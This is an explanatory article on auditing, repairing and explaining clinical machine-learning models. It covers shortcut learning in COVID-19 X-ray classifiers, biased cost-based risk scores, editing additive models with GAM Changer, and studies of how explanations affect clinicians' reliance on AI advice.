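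Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to keep the pattern, because patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. An auditor therefore needs to know what decision the model will inform.

### COVID-19 classifiers that read the labels

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited such models by training networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore classify every image correctly by recognising its source, without using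 any information from the lungs.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost just as much. The researchers checked whether the Spanish images were harder because some infected patients have no visible signs of the disease. The gap remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

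To find out what the classifiers were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the "L" or "R" that marks the side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or its edges. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another learns to tell them from real ones. It learned to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the side markers and the borders. The classifiers' outputs usually changed to match, but this alone could not show which of the alterations had affected them.

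The researchers therefore edited the X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost always had less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

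These edits are the strongest part of the audit because an edit with a control shows whether the model responds to a feature that a heat map led the auditor to suspect.

Some shortcuts might also have worked on the Spanish images. In both collections, networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. A classifier that relied on such clues could do well on an external test without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

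### Skin lesions and generated counterfactuals

Some of the same researchers later audited five classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is likely to be cancer (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*). For each classifier, they trained a generative model to alter a photograph until the classifier's output moved towards "benign" or "malignant", while keeping the picture realistic. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described what had changed.

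The physicians recognised some of the changes as medically sensible, such as differences in the pigment pattern within the lesion. Other changes did not make medical sense, including those in the texture of the surrounding skin and in the colour balance of the whole photograph, which a clinic could alter just by changing its lamps.

This method can reveal faults that a heat map would miss, since colour balance has no particular location to highlight. It also lets people who know what matters in a diagnosis name the change. But a generated image usually changes in several ways at once, and the generative model may add a change that only tends to accompany the one the classifier uses, so an auditor still has to alter the suspected property alone and run the classifier again.

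### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to look for shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks because they knew how the datasets were assembled. Side markers are also easy to recognise on a heat map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) shows that the task is harder for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

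The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one experiment, a network estimated a child's stage of bone development, and every training image from before puberty carried a small "MGH" hospital tag. Other networks trained on images with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it choose the linked answer more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this figure was below 10% for all three shortcuts.

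They then compared heat maps from the faulty and sound networks. The table shows how visually similar the maps were for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Heat-map method | Faulty network: match between map and tag | Sound network: match between map and tag | No tag in the image: match between the two networks' maps |
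|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound model was relying on it.

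The last column covers an auditor who happens to look only at images without the tag. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty network's maps looked much like the sound network's. With the other three methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the faulty network's maps contained some trace of the fault. This would be little help in practice, because an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

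Adebayo and colleagues tested two other types of explanation. The first, concept activation, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. It did not detect the blur, and when the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound networks looked alike. The second type lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It also helps only if the auditor knows which images to examine.

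Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some participants had received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
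| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept activation clearly rejected the faulty model. The results are a little more encouraging than the paper's title suggests, since heat maps and concept activation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point even without a warning. But a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a dangerous model, and showing influential training images lowered the sound model's rating too.

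*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A hospital needs the person looking at an explanation to notice the fault, and they may not notice it even if the explanation contains information about it.

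### Audits that need no explanation

Researchers have found some of the most serious faults in clinical models without explaining individual predictions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients were at the same score, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one hospital.

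Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm scored them as healthier. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

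A list of influential features would probably not have exposed the problem, because past spending and previous diagnoses are sensible predictors of cost. The fault was in choosing cost as the outcome, and the researchers found it by comparing the score with a separate measure of health.

An audit of a sepsis model needed even less information. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hundreds of hospitals without publishing how it calculated its scores. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

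The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own documents. At a threshold within the company's recommended range, it issued alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, so most of its correct alerts added little to what doctors already knew.

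These numbers are enough for a hospital to reject the model or use it differently, but they don't show why the model performed badly, and the pneumonia network would have passed a similar test.

Auditors can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If one of these "detectives" can tell COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach suits properties like blur, which heat maps failed to reveal in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. However,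 it can rule out only the shortcuts for which somebody has built a detective.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that gives developers an overview of a large X-ray collection and suggests which images a person should review. Its creators warn that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. A bigger collection can repeat the same difference between sick and healthy patients.

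### Which audit catches which fault

| Audit | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals | Fitting the quirks of the training records | The asthma pattern, and any shortcut that also works in the test set |
| Accuracy in another hospital | Poor performance, and shortcuts peculiar to one place | Shortcuts and treatment habits that the hospitals share |
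| Comparing groups on a separate measure of health | A badly chosen outcome, and unequal errors | Harm to groups that nobody compares |
| Checking the dataset for shortcuts | Known technical differences between sick and healthy patients' images | Differences nobody tests for, and whether the model uses the ones it finds |
| Reading an interpretable model | Effects that contradict medical knowledge, including unexpected ones | Wrong effects that look plausible, and patterns that only another model has learned |
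| Heat maps | Visible shortcuts in a particular place | Blur, colour balance, and shortcuts absent from the chosen images |
| Generated counterfactual images | Visible changes that move the output, including changes to the whole image | Changes that the generative model does not produce or the physicians do not notice |
| Editing one property at a time | Whether the model responds to a suspected shortcut | Anything the auditor has not thought to edit |

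Performance audits are good at showing that something is wrong with a model, and explanations help auditors work out what it is. Auditors can do both by reading an interpretable model, but only when an effect looks odd to someone with medical knowledge. A computer scientist, for example, might not have questioned the effect of chest pain.

### An audit that combines them

Suppose a hospital is considering an opaque model that uses health records and a chest X-ray to recommend which pneumonia patients to treat at home. An audit could run as follows.

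1. **Compare the prediction with the decision.** The auditors write down what the model predicts, what the hospital will do differently because of it, and what would have to be true for the prediction to justify that action. If the model predicts death under usual care, they record the assumption that low-risk patients would be equally safe at home. They also ask whether the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, as cost was for illness.

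2. **Inspect the records.** They find out where the sick and healthy patients' data came from, when staff recorded each value and what a missing value means. For the X-rays, they check whether side markers, sharpness, contrast or positioning differ between patients with good and bad outcomes.

3. **Measure performance locally.** They run the model on the hospital's recent patients without showing the results to the doctors who are treating them. They count missed cases and false alarms at the intended threshold, in separate groups of patients. They also separate the patients whom doctors had already sent home from those whom only the model would send home, because the outcomes of the second group cannot show what would happen under the new policy.

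4. **Read a second model.** They train an additive model on the same records and go through its graphs with doctors who treat pneumonia, marking every effect that seems to have the wrong direction. These graphs do not explain the opaque model, but they show which patterns it could have learned. The auditors then change each marked feature in the opaque model's inputs, for instance by adding a history of asthma, and record how its predictions move.

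5. **Look for visual shortcuts.** They produce heat maps and generated counterfactuals for a wide range of X-rays, including the model's errors. Physicians describe what they see before anyone tells them what the auditors suspect. The purpose is to collect suspicions, so a false alarm at this stage costs little.

6. **Test each suspicion.** They change one property at a time, such as a side marker or the contrast, and compare the effect with that of similar random changes. A suspicion that fails this test stays on record but does not count as a fault.

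7. **Test the audit itself.** If the supplier will cooperate, someone outside the audit team trains one copy of the model with a planted shortcut and another without it. If the auditors miss the planted fault, or find one in the sound copy, their failure to find faults in the real model means little.

8. **Try the model on decisions.** The assumption from step 1 may still be untested. Cooper and colleagues suggested in 1997 that researchers could randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors. Doctors could still overrule its advice, so this avoids sending patients home at random. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial of this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the predictions of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

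## Correcting a model once a fault is found

An audit can show that a pneumonia model treats a history of asthma as a sign of lower risk, but not what the model should predict instead. To repair the model, developers can change its calculation directly, or change what it learns from and retrain it. The table shows how the main options apply to the asthma fault. Caruana and colleagues mention several of them as ways developers could have repaired the 1990s neural network.

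| Repair | What it does about asthma | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the term | Replaces asthma's contribution with zero or a positive number and leaves every other term alone | Somebody has to choose the number |
| Delete the feature and retrain | Hides asthma from the algorithm | Related features can take over its effect |
| Constrain the curve to rise | Stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk | Settles the direction of the effect but not its size |
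| Change the training data | Leaves out patients with asthma, or relabels them all as deaths | The model learns nothing about these patients, or learns to treat intensive care as if it were death |
| Reweight the training data | Makes patients who don't fit the pattern count for more | The records must contain enough such patients |
| Retrain on new records | Learns from patients who received different care | Slow, sometimes unethical, and the new model needs its own audit |

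### Choosing a new value for asthma

Suppose an additive model has a baseline risk of 10% and an asthma term of −0.3. For a patient with asthma and no other contributions, the log odds are −2.197 − 0.3 = −2.497, a risk of about 7.6%. Setting the term to zero raises the prediction to 10%. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20% in real pneumonia records. This effect is a little smaller than in the example and corresponds to a term of about −0.22.

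Setting the asthma term to zero is convenient, but the value isn't based on a measurement. It gives patients with asthma an average risk, although doctors think their risk would be higher without prompt treatment. If the patient in the example had a 20% risk at home, the right term would be about +0.8. Nobody can tell from the records whether the true figure is +0.8 or +0.2, because they contain no untreated patients with asthma, and reweighting them can't fix that. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could redraw the term as positive, but the experts would have to get the number from other research or their own judgement.

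Patient records sometimes show which treatment has distorted a model's risk curve. In recent intensive care data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and then fell, although higher levels mean worse kidney function. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Dialysis is therefore a likely reason for the fall, but someone editing the model still wouldn't know how high the risk would be without it.

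### Why deleting a feature can fail

Deleting asthma from the data and retraining may not correct the model, because other features, such as inhaler use, can stand in for asthma. In an invented group of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 10% of those without asthma die, compared with 5% of those with it, and inhalers themselves make no difference. If inhaler users are more likely to have asthma, a model retrained without the asthma feature can still link inhalers to a lower risk of death.

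| | Uses an inhaler | No inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 80 patients, 4 deaths | 20 patients, 1 death |
| No asthma | 20 patients, 2 deaths | 880 patients, 88 deaths |

A model trained on both asthma and inhaler use can attribute the whole effect to asthma and none to inhalers. Suppose the developers delete asthma and retrain the model. The data contain 6 deaths among the 100 inhaler users and 89 among the other 900, so the model now predicts a risk of 6% for inhaler users and 9.9% for everyone else. Most patients with asthma still get the lower prediction, and so do 20 inhaler users who don't have asthma. The fault is also harder to recognise, because the model now attributes the effect to inhaler use.

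Setting the asthma term to zero in the finished model avoids this, because the other terms do not change. Patients with asthma get a risk of about 9% whether or not they use an inhaler. However, real models often divide an effect between related features before anyone edits them. In *Monotone models*, an online discussion among users and developers of the InterpretML software, Garve added an exact copy of one feature to a dataset, and the software gave each copy half the importance. Zeroing one copy would leave half the effect, so after an edit a model's developers should also examine the curves of related features.

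A constraint imposed during training can fail in the same way. In that discussion, Caruana gives the example of a dataset with two copies of a feature, where the developer requires only one copy's curve to rise. The algorithm meets the constraint but uses the other copy to undo its effect. The chart looks correct, but the predictions hardly change. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation therefore recommends training the model without the constraint and correcting the curve afterwards. It also warns that this correction does not affect pair terms. If risk must never fall with age, for example, the developer has to remove every pair that includes age.

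Garve objects that correcting a curve after training only alters what the model has learned, and that developers should deal with related features themselves. Another user, in a regulated industry, needs every curve to go in a fixed direction. Caruana agrees that constraints during training are best in that case, because every feature is constrained and none can undo the constraints on the others.

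### Editing curves in GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free program that lets doctors edit a generalized additive model (GAM) without writing code. The program shows one curve at a time, and the user selects part of it and chooses a tool. Interpolation replaces the selected part with a straight line between its ends. Alignment gives the whole selection the score at its left or right edge, or its average score. Deletion sets the selection's scores to zero.

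The monotonicity tool makes the selected part rise throughout, or fall throughout, with as little change as possible. It uses isotonic regression, which for a rising curve finds the new scores $g_b$ that solve

$$\min_{g} \sum_b n_b\,(g_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le g_3 \le \dots$$

Here $b$ indexes the small intervals that make up the curve, $f_b$ is the old score in interval $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of patients in it. If two neighbouring intervals have equal numbers of patients and scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the tool sets both scores to 0.5, which lowers the predicted risk of one group and raises that of the other. A doctor who doesn't want any patient's predicted risk to fall can use alignment to set both scores to 0.6.

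After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy, AUC and counts of correct and incorrect predictions. Users can see these results for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel lists the features on which the selected patients differ most from the rest. The program stores every edit with the time and a note, to which users can add their reason for the edit. Users can return to any earlier version, and must confirm all their edits before saving the model.

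### The sepsis and pneumonia edits

A physician on the research team used GAM Changer to edit a model trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model uses age, vital signs and 83 keywords from the recorded reason for the visit to predict whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. Its AUC was 0.865 before editing. The physician discussed each change with three other researchers on a video call. The table shows breathing rate and blood pressure as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

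| Feature | Problem in the curve | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A peak near 96 °F (35.6 °C), although a slightly colder child is no safer | Straight line from 95 to 96.5 °F |
| Temperature | A dip between 103 and 104 °F (39.4 and 40 °C) | Flattened |
| Temperature | Small dips between 104 and 105.5 °F | Made to rise throughout |
| Breathing rate | Falling risk at more than 21 breaths a minute below normal | Flattened |
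| Breathing rate | Fluctuations from 7 to 40 above normal | Made to rise throughout |
| Systolic blood pressure | Falling risk at more than 15 mmHg below normal | Raised to the score at −15 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Fluctuations around 60 to 80 above normal | Straight line |

The team suspected that the dip at 103 to 104 °F came from doctors waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician feared that a child could die because their temperature fell in such a dip, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

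The choice of tool also depended on medical knowledge. The monotonicity tool removed the fluctuations in the breathing-rate curve but kept most of a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. A straight line would also have removed the fluctuations, but it would have erased the plateau. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, and seldom need treatment for sepsis.

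The physician accepted more false alarms when editing the model's treatment of blood pressure. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings more than 20 mmHg below normal, and those readings were probably errors. The physician still raised their predicted risk, because missing sepsis is worse than checking a healthy child. For the same reason, the team left unchanged a sudden rise in predicted risk above 95 mmHg. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

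None of these edits changed the outcome the model had learned to predict. The records it learned from show which children received treatment for sepsis, so the model may still reproduce doctors' habits even where its curves look medically sensible.

The team also edited the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues had trained. They set the asthma term to zero and called this a conservative step, since the true effect may be positive. Predicted risk jumped by 4.89 percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87. They replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line so that patients just below the jump would not miss care. They also raised the curve after 100, where predicted risk had fallen to that of patients 30 years younger. The earlier *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports the same fall in a random forest and in XGBoost, where it is harder to detect.

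### Objections to editing by hand

The edit to the curve after age 100 reduced accuracy by only 0.0004, or two extra errors in the 5,000 patients used for checking. Only 28 of those patients were in the edited age range, so the edit produced a new false alarm for 7% of the people it could affect. Most of those 28 were women, because women live longer. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the effect on this group, and could just as easily miss an edit that withheld care from a small group.

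Accuracy can also make a good edit look bad, since correcting the asthma term should make the model fit the records slightly worse. The program can show how many predictions an edit changes, but not whether the new predictions are right for the hospital's decision.

An edit can introduce the editor's own mistake or prejudice, and it can remove useful evidence. Lengerich and colleagues treat sudden jumps in risk as possible signs that doctors are applying a rigid threshold. If patients over 86 die more often because they receive less treatment, smoothing the jump hides a problem in their care. The hospital should keep the original curve and investigate it.

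People who edit a model also disagree about what to change. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, and fell once they passed 8%. One suggested task was to raise the score for people with very little debt. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, since people with few debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of these five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth kept the pattern.

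One of the seven participants thought that retraining the model until it learned the expected patterns was more objective than editing it. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". All seven gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment, but Wang and colleagues had recruited them through the InterpretML project's website. They all already built additive models at work, and only two worked in healthcare.

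Doctors have similar trouble deciding what counts as a fault. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues had two senior physicians and a developer spend four hours inspecting 85 graphs from a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care. The reviewers found problems in 33 graphs and removed 18, including five made invalid by a change in how the hospital measured blood clotting. They also removed all five terms that combined two variables, because they could not work out their clinical meaning.

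The final model had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.646 before the inspection. But a version with the 80 single-feature curves and no pairs already had an AUC of 0.681, so the improvement probably came from dropping the pairs. Removing the other 13 graphs barely lowered the AUC. The team noticed they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and to trust the algorithm more when a graph was hard to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would make different choices.

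GAM Changer's subgroup results, list of related features and edit history are meant to address these objections. One data scientist said that auditors could use the history to check a model. Wang and colleagues concede that none of this prevents users from deliberately adding bias or manipulating predictions, and call for guidelines on editing. A hospital could also ask two clinicians to edit separate copies of the model and then discuss every difference. This would show where they disagree, but would not reveal an error they both made.

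### Repairing opaque image models

An opaque image model has no separate curve for a feature such as asthma that developers could redraw, so they usually repair it with more training. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, compared several methods on a well-known shortcut in chest X-rays, the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

The researchers trained networks on X-rays in which most collapsed lungs had a drain and most other lungs did not. They tested the networks separately on images that fitted this pattern and on images that reversed it. The table gives the AUCs for a standard network.

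| Repair | Images that fit the pattern | Images that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Penalising information about drains during training | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Recalibrating images with and without drains separately | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Without repair, the network was nearly perfect on the usual images, but on the reversed ones it ranked a lung with a drain but no collapse above an untreated collapsed lung 77% of the time.

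Developers can freeze the rest of the network and retrain only its last layer on a small set of images in which drains and collapsed lungs are not correlated. This form of reweighting is possible because some of the images show one without the other. Retraining helped, but the network still did worse than chance on the images in which the correlation was reversed.

Recalibration corrects the network's output without changing the network. Suppose that 75% of training images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without a drain. The correction removes this difference by dividing the predicted odds by three for images with a drain and multiplying them by three for the others. A prediction of 60% for an image with a drain becomes 33%, and a prediction of 40% for an image without one becomes 67%. Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible correction for each group on the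 same principle. Recalibration works much like editing an additive model's term for drains, except that it adjusts the output of an opaque model.

The repair's success suggests that the network had also learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but its last step gave too much weight to the drain. However, the repair reduced the AUC on ordinary images from 0.995 to 0.73, and it requires the hospital to know whether each new X-ray shows a drain. It can also overcorrect. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained image model, it raised the AUC on reversed images from 0.57 to 0.87 but lowered it on ordinary ones from 0.89 to 0.76. The test sets had only 100 images, and many of the drain labels came from another network.

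Developers can also have experts mark the relevant areas of images, then penalise the model for using other areas, as Barnett and colleagues did with mammograms. Kina and Petersen report that simple recalibration did better than a similar method by Saab and colleagues on one set of chest X-rays. Marking areas takes experts' time, and the penalty can't remove a shortcut that lies inside a marked area or affects the whole image.

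Rankings of these methods can easily change because the results depend heavily on each method's settings. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a network with guidance from specialist "teacher" networks and compares this with two methods that give more weight to difficult cases. It ran those two methods with their recommended settings, without tuning them to its own data, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

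All these repairs work only if someone has already found the shortcut or marked the right region. They also give developers less control than an edit to an additive model. When a doctor changes the curve for ages over 100, only patients over 100 get new predictions. Retraining an opaque network can change the prediction for any patient, so developers have to repeat the whole audit.

### No results from patients

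None of these studies tested a repaired model in patient care. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but their paper reports no results from patients. Hegselmann and colleagues used old records, and Kina and Petersen used stored images. Recent papers on editing additive models include *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), on detecting storm clouds in satellite images, and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, on ground movement in earthquakes.

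A hospital could start by running the original and edited models side by side, without showing doctors either result, and reviewing every patient on whom the models disagree. For the asthma edit, this would show how many more patients the hospital would admit, but not whether admitting them would save lives.

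## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Even a well-repaired model can help patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it. They need to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and developers hope that explanations will help them tell the difference. Researchers have tested this on doctors and nurses, mostly with written cases and stored images. Some studies asked clinicians whether they trusted or understood the model, while others recorded what clinicians decided, which is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. The two kinds of study often give different results, because an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions.

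### Two opposite mistakes

A clinician who accepts wrong advice is over-relying on the model, and one who rejects right advice is under-relying on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) measures over-reliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Researchers can measure under-reliance in the same way, as the percentage of right predictions that a person rejects. For a yes-or-no decision, the person's accuracy is then

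$$A = p\,(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

where $p$ is the share of the advice that is right, $u$ is under-reliance and $o$ is over-reliance.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 head scans. A doctor rejects 20% of its right answers and accepts 50% of its wrong ones. That makes 16 + 10 = 26 errors, or an accuracy of 74%. An explanation makes the doctor more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right, so the doctor rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 80%, although the doctor has become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The table shows how the same change affects accuracy when the AI is less accurate.

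| Share of advice that is right | Doctor's accuracy before | Doctor's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 59% | 55% |

If a trial reports only average accuracy, readers can't tell whether doctors became better at judging the AI's advice or simply agreed with it more often. The average also depends on how much wrong advice the researchers included.

### What clinicians say about explanations

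*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of models that analyse medical images. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly, for example with a questionnaire or a test of diagnostic accuracy.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
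|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in care | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection from the AI's errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust rose in 24 of the 33 assessments, but this is an improvement only if the models were reliable enough to justify it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's errors, and their results were mixed. In one of them, ten clinicians accepted the AI's answer 86% of the time, even on cases where its answer was deliberately wrong for the test. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists tested on six kinds of AI output often understood less than they thought.

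*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a deterioration model similar to eCARTv5. The types were attributions, which score each feature's contribution as SHAP does, counterfactuals, and rules that list conditions sufficient to keep the patient's risk above the alert threshold. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw all three types, in random order, for each of five patients. They rated their agreement, from −2 to +2, with statements such as that the explanation had increased trust in the model.

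| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Changes to the clinician's list of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The last row reports changes in the clinicians' rankings rather than ratings. Before seeing any explanation, the clinicians ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's danger, and they could revise the ranking after each explanation. Attribution explanations led to the most changes in position. Brown and colleagues recommend prioritizing this type, but all five patients were at high risk, so the clinicians had no false alarms to reject, and no group saw the predictions without explanations. The revised rankings show that clinicians moved towards the model's assessment of the patient, but not whether that assessment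 was better than their own.

Clinicians may limit their trust in ways that a rating would not show. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that predicts which of four conditions a patient needs treatment for. The psychologists liked its plots of uncertainty and its lists of evidence for and against each prediction. But they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted continuing evidence that it performed well.

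Clinicians sometimes rely on AI advice even when they say they are sceptical of it, according to research cited by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) measured both opinions and decisions in a small survey about chest X-rays. They call their 33 participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. Most participants (88%) agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. On a five-point scale for understandability, heat maps scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24). A box around the abnormality combined with a written report scored 4.18, the highest of the eight methods tested.

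Half of the AI's diagnoses in the survey were false, and 50% of the participants trusted false ones. Even with the top-rated explanation, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The explanations did not necessarily cause these errors, since some participants might have misread the X-rays without any AI, but the top-rated one did not prevent them.

### A model trained to mislead

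In a much larger trial, published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

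Every participant first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the team trained to predict a patient's age from the X-ray. They then presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia, so it gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

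The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

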